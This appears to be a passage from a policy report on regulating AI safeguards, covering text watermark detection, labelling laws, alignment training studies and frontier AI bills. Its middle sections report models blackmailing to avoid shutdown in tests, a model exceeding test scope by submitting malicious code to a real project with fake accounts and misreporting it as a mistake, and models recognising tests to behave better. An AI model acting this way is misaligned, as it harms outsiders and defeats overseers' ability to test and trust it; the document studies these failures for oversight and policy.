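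Outside researchers got weaker results for SynthID-Text. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran the public version of the software on two downloadable models, using 500 open-ended questions.

| Test | Passage length | False positives | Passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, textGrain | 200 tokens | 1% | about 80% |
| OpenAI, textGrain | 400 tokens | 1% | about 95% |
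| Nemecek and colleagues, SynthID-Text | 200 tokens | 1% | 39% |
| Nemecek and colleagues, SynthID-Text | 400 tokens | 1% | 56–59% |
| Mistral, Keyrings | 256 tokens | 0.1% | 91–95% |

The rates are not directly comparable because the models and texts differ, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simpler detector than the best one available for SynthID-Text. Still, the two companies were testing their own products, and the only independent result is by far the lowest.

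Most of these rates are also based on a threshold too loose for checking text at scale. If the scores of marked passages vary about as much as those of unmarked ones, a detector that catches 80 percent of marked passages at a 1 percent false-positive rate would catch only about 14 percent at a false-positive rate of one in 90,000. Longer passages would help, but many posts, reviews and messages are shorter than 200 tokens.

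Watermarks are even harder to detect in computer code. Nemecek and colleagues had the same models solve 364 programming problems and found that detection was barely better than chance. Between 25 and 31 percent of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

Editing weakens the signal quickly. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10 percent of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing 25 percent cut it to 17 percent. Small changes can do this much damage partly because these methods typically use the preceding words as well as the key, so a changed word can also spoil the evidence from the words after it. Anthropic expects its own watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. That may be true of its method, but small edits hid many of the marks in OpenAI's tests.

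### What the laws require

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that offer AI generators must put a visible or audible label on content that could confuse the public, and they must add a hidden record to the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploaded files for that record and label the content for users. If the record is missing but the platform finds other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI.

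Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets separate duties for providers of AI systems and for the organisations that use them, called deployers. Providers must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that the content is artificial. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes and about some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

These duties began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted that summer, gave providers four more months to start marking the output of systems already on the EU market (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). That period ended on 2 December. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

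The European Commission published a code of practice in June 2026 that gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Its drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens for text because watermarking could harm the quality of very short passages. In the SynthID-Text test, detectors missed most passages of that length.

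California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and sound but not text. Developers of generators with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden record in the content, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to August 2026. From January 2027, it will also require large platforms to show users the provenance data that comes with a file and forbid them from knowingly removing it.

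| Law | In force | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling rules | September 2025 | Equipment requirement |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | August 2026; December 2026 for older systems | Performance requirement without a defined test |
| California's AI Transparency Act | August 2026; January 2027 for platforms | Mostly an equipment requirement |

China and California mainly specify what a product must include, and an inspector can open a file and see whether the record is there. The EU instead regulates how well marks work, requiring them to be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but Article 50 sets no minimum detection rate or limit on false positives. Companies can probably meet some version of that standard for prose. The SynthID-Text results suggest that current watermarks are almost undetectable in code, so a strict reading would make the rule technology-forcing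 there, while a lenient one would excuse companies from marking most code.

### Signs of compliance

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the law applied and found adequate watermarking in 38 percent and adequate deepfake labels in 8 percent. Repeating the survey now and comparing the results with this baseline would be a simple way for regulators to measure what the law has changed.

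According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November 2026, and 103 of them had signed its section on marking and detection. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image generator Midjourney and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not among them. Article 50 binds providers that serve the EU market whether or not they sign.

The law has clearly changed what companies do with text. OpenAI had kept its text watermark unreleased, but in October 2026 it announced it would start marking eligible ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks. ChatGPT text stays unmarked by default elsewhere, which suggests OpenAI would not have acted without the rule. Anthropic also cites the AI Act as its reason for watermarking Claude's text, but it marks text worldwide because it has no reliable way to limit the mark to Europe. Carmakers, by contrast,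 were adopting stability control voluntarily before the mandate.

It is much harder to tell whether the marks work in these products. Anthropic announced in August that it would soon offer a detection tool, but on 20 November *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reported that most people still could not test for the mark. OpenAI gives its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Nemecek and colleagues report that no company has published matching samples of its own model's output with and without the watermark. Companies also do not disclose whether they switch the watermark off for predictable text such as code.

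Images and sound are easier to check. OpenAI offers a public verification tool for both, and any C2PA software can read signed metadata. People still have to know that these tools exist, unless a platform reads the mark and displays a label. In February 2024, long before the EU required marks, Meta announced how it would label AI content on its platforms.

### Costs and errors

Anthropic reports that watermarking has a negligible effect on speed and uses no extra tokens, so a watermarked model costs the same to run. The effect on quality also seems small. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, watermarking changed prose no more than running the same model a second time did. Of the two models tested on programming, one wrote correct programs 3.1 percentage points less often with the watermark, and the other showed no measurable loss.

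Users objected anyway. Within days of Anthropic's announcement, thousands of people were discussing the watermark online, and many were convinced that it would ruin code or identify them personally. The business press reported that some cancelled subscriptions. A tool said to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. The evidence on quality does not support this reaction, but as with the seat-belt interlock, a rule can fail because of what people believe about it. The worry about identification is harder to answer, because a company could trace text by giving each customer a different key, and only an audit could show that it doesn't. Anthropic denies that its watermark identifies anyone.

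False accusations are probably the largest drawback. A student or job applicant may have to prove they wrote the work, and only the company that made the detector may be able to check the result. Even a correct detection is easy to misread. Claude's watermark shows that Claude was probably involved, but it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If a person writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English version carries the mark because Claude chose every word.

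Separate keys make this problem worse. Each company's detector finds only that company's watermark, so a teacher checking whether an AI wrote an essay would have to try several. With ten detectors, each with a 1 percent false-positive rate, a human-written essay would have almost a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

### A test regulators could run

Text watermarks are easier to test than misuse filters because nobody has to judge whether an answer is dangerous. A regulator could generate several thousand passages through ordinary accounts, mix them with human-written text from before chatbots existed, and run everything through the company's detector. It could then edit the passages by a fixed amount and repeat the test. The same passage should get the same score each time from the same version of the detector, so this test would avoid the inconsistency that led to the airbag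 test dummy's rejection.

Checking for rare false alarms takes more text. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 90,000, the regulator would need to test about 270,000 human-written passages and find no false alarms. Old books and newspapers could supply these passages cheaply. The main obstacles are legal and institutional. Regulators need access to the detectors, and there is no agreement on the passage lengths, subjects, edits and false-positive rates that a test should use. Nemecek and colleagues propose a shared test protocol, accredited auditors and detectors that report a score instead of only a verdict.

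### Whether to require marks early

The best argument for an early mandate is that marks become more useful as more generators apply them. Suppose 40 of every 100 images online are AI-made. If 38 percent of those carry a mark that survives, about 15 are marked. Of the 85 images left, 25 are AI-made, so an unmarked image has a 29 percent chance of being artificial. If 95 percent carry a surviving mark, only 2 of the 62 unmarked images are AI-made, or about 3 percent. No single company can achieve this by marking its own output, and a company that marks alone may lose customers. Stability control did not have this problem, because it protected each buyer regardless of how many other cars had it.

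The same figures support the main argument against an early mandate. People who are used to seeing labels may treat an unlabelled image as genuine, even though at low coverage it often isn't. Similarly, Southern (2026) notes in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* that a missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text.

High coverage does not fully solve this, because the missing marks are not random. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that applies no mark, or run a downloaded model without one. The 2 unmarked AI images in the example could include most of the deliberate fakes, and they would appear among images people have good reason to trust. Marks should work well against accidental confusion, such as a joke image that spreads without its context, and much less well against organised fraud.

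*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises press coverage in which the Cambridge researcher Walter Pasquarelli points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. That suggests labels influence people, but it doesn't show that labelling makes them less likely to be deceived. The effect may also fade as labels become common, as the high-mounted brake light's did.

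The argument for requiring marks early is fairly strong for images, video and sound. Signed metadata is cheap, uses an open standard and rarely raises a false alarm. Platforms can do much to fix its main weakness by keeping the data and showing it to users. California's requirement that platforms preserve provenance data, which takes effect in 2027, may therefore do more good than another requirement on generators.

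The EU required AI-generated text to be marked before it had a test for the marks, and readers gain little from a watermark they cannot check. The EU could still learn from starting early if it required companies to let independent testers examine their detectors and to publish error rates by language, length and subject. Until those figures exist, schools, employers and courts should not treat a detected text watermark as proof of who wrote something.

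## Training models to behave well and testing the result

Filters and content marks deal with what people do with a model. A model that works by itself for hours, with access to email and the internet, can also do harm that nobody asked for. Alignment training is the main safeguard against such harm. Researchers can make it work very well in a particular test, but they can't yet tell how far the improvement extends beyond it. Newer models also more often detect that they are in a test.

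### What alignment training does

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The model can then continue almost any passage, including a story about a murderous computer. Further training changes which continuations are likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good answers and trains the model to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

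Both methods adjust billions of numbers by tiny amounts. The developer trains the model on a limited set of cases and relies on it to generalise, meaning to behave similarly in other cases. Nobody writes a line of code that forbids blackmail, the way an engineer programs stability control to brake the right front wheel when the rear slides out.

Gaps in the cases covered by safety training can matter a great deal. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to prevent a shutdown. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, but in the tests the model acted as an agent, reading email and using software tools. The researchers think that where the safety training did not apply, the model fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on,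 such as science fiction about disobedient machines. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

### Which training carried over

Kutasov and colleagues measured misconduct with honeypots, which are invented situations that give a model an opportunity to do something wrong. Theirs involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first generated thousands of similar situations, kept about 10,000 examples in which the model did nothing wrong, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

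The researchers then improved the answers by giving the model extra instructions while it generated the examples, such as to act openly and think carefully about its role. They removed these instructions before training. The examples still showed a model resisting temptation, but it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on them cut misconduct to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1 percent.

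However, training on cases like the test did not improve the models' results in a broader audit of their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, had a blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The training made the honeypot score a less useful warning, because the score improved much more than the model's general conduct.

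Examples less similar to the test worked better. In these conversations, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The model faces no temptation itself and uses no tools. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did best in the broader audit.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the full method, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. (The misuse filter uses a different constitution.) When the researchers left out this step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

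In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate in tests fell from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that some alignment training generalises, but a model that still commits blackmail in about a fifth of tests is far from safe.

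The same training method might not produce the same result in every model. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and warn that other developers may get different results. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on earlier. An inspector who checked only the fine-tuning examples could therefore approve two models that behave differently.

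Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its scoring if its training tasks rewarded that. They also acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

Events in the summer of 2026 justified that caution. By May, Anthropic had applied its newer methods to every model released since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail-style tests. Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, was released in June and presumably had similar training, but in July it attacked a stranger's software project.

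### Replaying the July incident

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could hack by having them find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. It left internet access on and turned the usual hacking filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

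In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press for approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that another developer spotted the code and posted a warning. Mythos 5 called the code an honest mistake and tried to add it again. Nobody approved the change, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

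Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted its code. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary and let the model carry on, while a simulator with no internet access imitated the outside world.

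They prepared 16 edits indicating that the target was real and unrelated to the test. They wrote in one that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and in another that the attack would have consequences for real people. It took about four edits on average before Mythos 5, when asked, was more likely than not to say correctly that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

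The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack. Attacks fell from 25 to 3 in 25 runs, or 12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 31 percent. This rate does not measure how often Mythos 5 disobeys a user, because the instruction appeared in the model's own notes, where such orders would not normally be. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Even so, a regulator who had only questioned Mythos 5 would have concluded that it understood the limits and would respect them.

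The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were poor. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. The model sometimes also treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that allowed the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they did not have the training records to check. Anthropic investigated similar reasoning in an earlier Mythos 5 incident and could not find a single root cause.

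#### A wider test

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a record of failed attempts, which increased the incentive to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, as a share of runs, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

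| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
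| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both score zero in this table, but Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it would be difficult. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might overcome the difficulties, and OpenAI's later models did attack more often. A regulator who set a maximum attack rate would pass both models without noticing the difference.

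### Models that recognise a test

The rate for Anthropic's models fell from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suggests that better training helped, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall came from better training and how much from models recognising the test. Mythos 5 said unprompted that it might be in an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, but identified the run as an alignment test in 45 percent when the researchers asked afterwards. Newer Anthropic models raised the possibility unprompted far more often.

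A simple calculation shows how recognition could distort the result. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of situations that it takes to be real, recognises a share a of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Then:

measured misconduct = r × (1 − a)

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, its measured misconduct is 1 percent. For recognition alone to explain the whole fall in measured misconduct from 60 to 0.3 percent, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise more than 99 percent of the tests. That would be hard to do, so some of the improvement is probably real. But nobody can directly measure the share of tests a model recognises, because it may recognise a test without writing that it has.

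Models can also suspect that their surroundings are simulated without suspecting that anyone is checking their conduct. This can distort the result in the opposite direction, because a model may attack more readily if it thinks the target is fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 percent for the others. Astra's 32 percent attack rate might therefore overstate how often it would attack in real work.

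Dismissing the rate for that reason would be unwise, though. In July, Mythos 5 mistook real targets for simulated ones. OpenAI has found signs that models mistook real work for a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing around it is real.

#### The Volkswagen diesels

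A car's steel crumples in a crash test as it would on the road, whether or not anyone is measuring. Carmakers can design a car around the test, as they did with airbags, but customers drive a car with the same structure and airbag as the one tested.

Emissions tests proved easier to cheat. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software recognised the official test. According to the agency's notice of violation, the software used clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The emissions controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by using onboard equipment to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

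Engineers programmed Volkswagen's software to recognise the test. A language model can acquire the same ability as it becomes more capable, even if its developer never intended it. The developer is then less to blame, but the test is just as unreliable. The problem is also harder to fix, because an inspector cannot find a particular piece of code and order the company to delete it.

Regulators caught Volkswagen with evidence from ordinary driving. AI developers can similarly search records of real tasks for misconduct, as OpenAI did when it looked for signs that models thought they were in a simulation. A few drives were enough to expose Volkswagen because its diesel cars polluted on every trip, but serious misconduct by a model may occur only once in thousands of tasks, and someone may have been hurt by the time developers find it.

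Developers can also use software to monitor the reasoning a model writes while it works, which can catch misconduct that its final answer conceals. This is a useful extra check, but its reliability depends on how closely the written reasoning matches what the model does.

### Whether any test could be enough

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that the trouble with testing AI goes deeper than the quality of the tests. Its argument has five steps:

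1. A regulator who approves a product because of a test has to predict how the product will behave in situations that the test did not include.
2. A sound prediction needs a causal theory connecting the test result to later performance.
3. Crash tests have such a theory. Physics explains why a car that protects people at one speed should also protect them at lower speeds.
4. Deep-learning models learn statistical patterns from data, and no comparable theory explains how they will respond to something new.
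5. A good score on an AI benchmark therefore cannot guarantee safe behaviour in use.

The paper concludes that regulators should require human oversight where the risks are high and concentrate on explaining the risks elsewhere.

The training experiments support the fourth step. Training on thousands of examples of a model resisting temptation reduced misconduct by about a third, while training on a much smaller collection of advice nearly eliminated it. Kutasov and colleagues suggest possible reasons, but they have no theory that would have predicted these results.

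The third step is weaker than it looks, because a causal theory supports a guarantee only for the people and situations it covers. The physics behind the airbag test was sound, but airbags still killed children and small adults in much slower crashes because the test dummy was the size of an average man.

Stability control is a counterexample to the second step. Kahane used four crash counts to estimate that it reduced fatal rollovers by 59.5 percent. The formula included no physics, so the result didn't depend on anyone knowing how the system worked. For anti-lock brakes, the theory and track tests were encouraging, but crash records showed almost no net effect on fatal crashes. NHTSA also lacked a guarantee for stability control, but a statistical estimate with a margin of error was enough to justify a mandate.

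The best reply is that crash statistics could predict later results because so little changed. The stability-control systems of 2012 worked on the same principle as those of 2003, on similar roads, and physics gave good reason to expect similar results. AI models change within months, and people keep finding new uses for them. The attack rate of Mythos 5 would have been a terrible predictor of the rate for Mythos 5.1. Crash records also came from the roads where the system had to work, whereas testers invent the situations in a benchmark, and a model may recognise them.

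This reply preserves much of the paper's conclusion, but for a different reason. A regulator can predict how a technology will perform from a causal theory or from a representative sample of real use. Regulators had both for stability control but currently have neither for alignment training. Good records of how models behave in real work could support a requirement even if nobody understood the models, provided the records were extensive and recent enough.

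Tests would have to be very large to detect rare misbehavior reliably. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. Even if those runs were independent and a fair sample of real use, a true rate of up to about 1 percent would be consistent with that result. Across a million similar tasks, a rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 attempts.

### Too little data for a mandate

Nobody has counted the harm that alignment training should prevent. There is no complete list of incidents, and no count of the tasks in which one could have happened. Järviniemi and colleagues cite incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, so the problem isn't confined to one company.

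It is also hard to isolate the effect of the training in real use. NHTSA could compare the same car model before and after it gained stability control, but AI developers usually change a model's abilities, alignment training and other training at the same time. The same problem kept NHTSA from isolating the effect of LED brake lights. Kutasov and colleagues avoided it by changing one thing at a time in the laboratory, but their measurements came from invented situations.

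Cost is less of an obstacle, since the advice data came to only 3 million tokens and developers train large models on trillions. Excessive caution would be a more serious drawback, because a model that treats every outside system as forbidden is useless to a company that wants to test its own defences with it. A regulator would need to measure how often a model refuses legitimate work as well as how often it misbehaves.

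Alignment training is already widespread, so a law that only required developers to do some would change almost nothing. Developers have not agreed on a method that a law could name, and requiring the advice method would fix in law a technique that may work differently at another company.

A maximum rate of misconduct would be more flexible, but it would need a reliable test. In the July replay, the result depended partly on how the researchers worded a question. When they asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six models gave answers that clashed with their behaviour. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models clearly did so. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, classified the results, although the Sixth Circuit had wanted instruments to decide compliance. A developer could also train on cases like the test, as Anthropic once did, and pass without making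 the model much safer. A model might also behave better because it is being tested, a problem that did not arise with the airbag dummies, even though their readings were inconsistent.

NHTSA has declined to require technologies with better evidence than alignment training has. It left roll stability control out of the 2007 rule for lack of crash data, and it shelved a requirement for anti-lock brakes after disappointing crash data. By the same standard, a regulator should not yet require a particular kind of alignment training or a particular score.

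However, waiting is less likely to help with AI than it was with cars. Vehicles with a new device stay on the road for years, and their crashes enter public records whether or not the manufacturer cooperates. A developer may replace a model within months, and most of the evidence about how the model behaves is on the company's computers. Better data will probably not become available unless someone is required to collect it, which is the main argument for starting with audits and reporting requirements.

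For now, a regulator can more easily check what a model can access than how it tends to behave. The AI Security Institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in its hacking tests. An inspector can verify this kind of restriction by trying to connect to an outside website, and it works whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested.

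## What to require before the evidence is complete

No AI safeguard has a field record like the one NHTSA had for stability control in 2007. Most general AI laws require developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, to assess the models' risks, publish plans for reducing them and report serious incidents, rather than to install a particular safeguard. These process requirements are unlikely to lock in a poor technology, but they make people safer only if a company or regulator acts on what it learns.

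### Laws, promises and bills

California's SB 53 is typical. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a company for breaking its own plan, but the law sets no minimum for how much the plan must reduce the risk. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

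The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The duty to reduce risks goes further than California's, but the Act does not define how much reduction is enough.

The US government has so far relied mainly on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the areas it covers. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

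The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted the dates listed by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

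That promise includes no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company can keep it by signing a contract. The carmakers' braking pledge was also modest, but it specified a test and a share of vehicles, so outsiders could check the result.

Three bills in Congress would go further. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

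The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Kind of rule |
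|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Process |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Process |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 | Mostly process |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Process |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Pending | Process, with a power to block models |
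| MONITOR Act | Pending | Licence before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Process and performance, with standards still to be written |

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released their draft on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Progress was already slow in mid-September, when Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

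Some proposals do name a function. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). A regulator could test this by ordering a drill and timing it. Like a misuse filter, though, the switch would work only on computers that the developer controls.

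The administration also has a framework for reviewing new models, which it had not published by October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models it covers. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect make this approach official. If the Act also made the criteria public, it would help researchers as well as companies, because outsiders can't learn much from test results without knowing the criteria.

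### Reasons to wait

A rule written too early can stay in force after the conditions it was written for have changed. In the 1990s carmakers still had to design airbags to protect an unbelted dummy, although most people wore seat belts by then.

AI methods change much faster than airbags did. Anthropic's misuse filter, for example, became far cheaper to run within about a year. If a law had required the older design, companies would have had to keep paying for it until the law changed.

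Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, made a similar point in a statement published by Capitol Releases when the original FRONTIER Act came out. Freedman argued against trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place", and called for competing private verifiers who answer for real-world results. Freedman supported the bill, so the objection was to rigid rules rather than early ones.

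Other critics worry about conflicting rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws. Londono thinks experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

Congress has moved away from overriding state AI laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The original FRONTIER Act also aimed for uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.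 Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The burden of a patchwork depends on how much the rules differ. A company can probably send much the same safety plan to California and New York, but it would have more trouble if two states tested the same model in different ways and set different pass marks. Londono's objection is therefore stronger against performance requirements than against reporting duties.

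A regulator also needs enough staff to apply a rule. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a proposed federal check on new models would have real force only if CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could keep up with every release. An understaffed regulator would have to either delay harmless models or approve models it had not properly examined.

### Reasons to act early

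Waiting is useful only if evidence arrives in the meantime, and AI companies hold most of the evidence about how their models behave.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before acting leads governments to neglect some risks. They point out that defenders of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used similar demands to delay regulation. They conclude that AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence about the risks. That history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more research into harms it may be causing. But it doesn't show that any particular safeguard works, and NHTSA was right to wait for crash data on anti-lock brakes.

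Governor Newsom of California requested a report on the same problem in 2024. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept evidence beyond observed harm, including simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, because the science of testing AI is immature. They favour transparency, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harm, but take no position on particular bills.

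Bommasani and colleagues warn that powerful AI could cause irreversible harm, though they acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely this is. They also argue that early policy is more valuable because early choices about a technology shape what comes later. The airbag test shows that an early mistake can last as long as an early success.

Accepting weaker evidence also means making more mistakes, such as NHTSA's overly optimistic 1977 forecast for automatic restraints. Lawmakers can tolerate more of these mistakes if the rule is easy to change.

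Rulemaking is slow, which is another reason to start early. Airbags took 28 years to go from NHTSA's first proposal to a requirement for all new cars, and backup cameras took ten years from the act of Congress to full compliance. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but the standards and routine testing would come after companies had replaced many of today's models.

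### What a review is worth

Suppose an AI harm costs $10 billion a year, and a proposed rule would cost $1 billion a year. There is a 30 percent chance that the rule would halve the harm, saving $5 billion a year, and a 70 percent chance that it would do nothing. The average net benefit of acting now is:

0.3 × $5 billion − $1 billion = $0.5 billion a year

Once lawmakers know whether the rule works, they can keep it only if it does. They then have a 30 percent chance of gaining $4 billion a year and a 70 percent chance of paying and gaining nothing:

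0.3 × ($5 billion − $1 billion) = $1.2 billion a year

The difference of $0.7 billion is what they save, on average, by not paying for a useless rule.

Now suppose that the answer comes after three years, and compare three policies over ten years, without discounting.

| Policy | First three years | Next seven years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | $1.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $5.0 billion |
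| Wait, then adopt the rule if it works | $0 | $8.4 billion | $8.4 billion |
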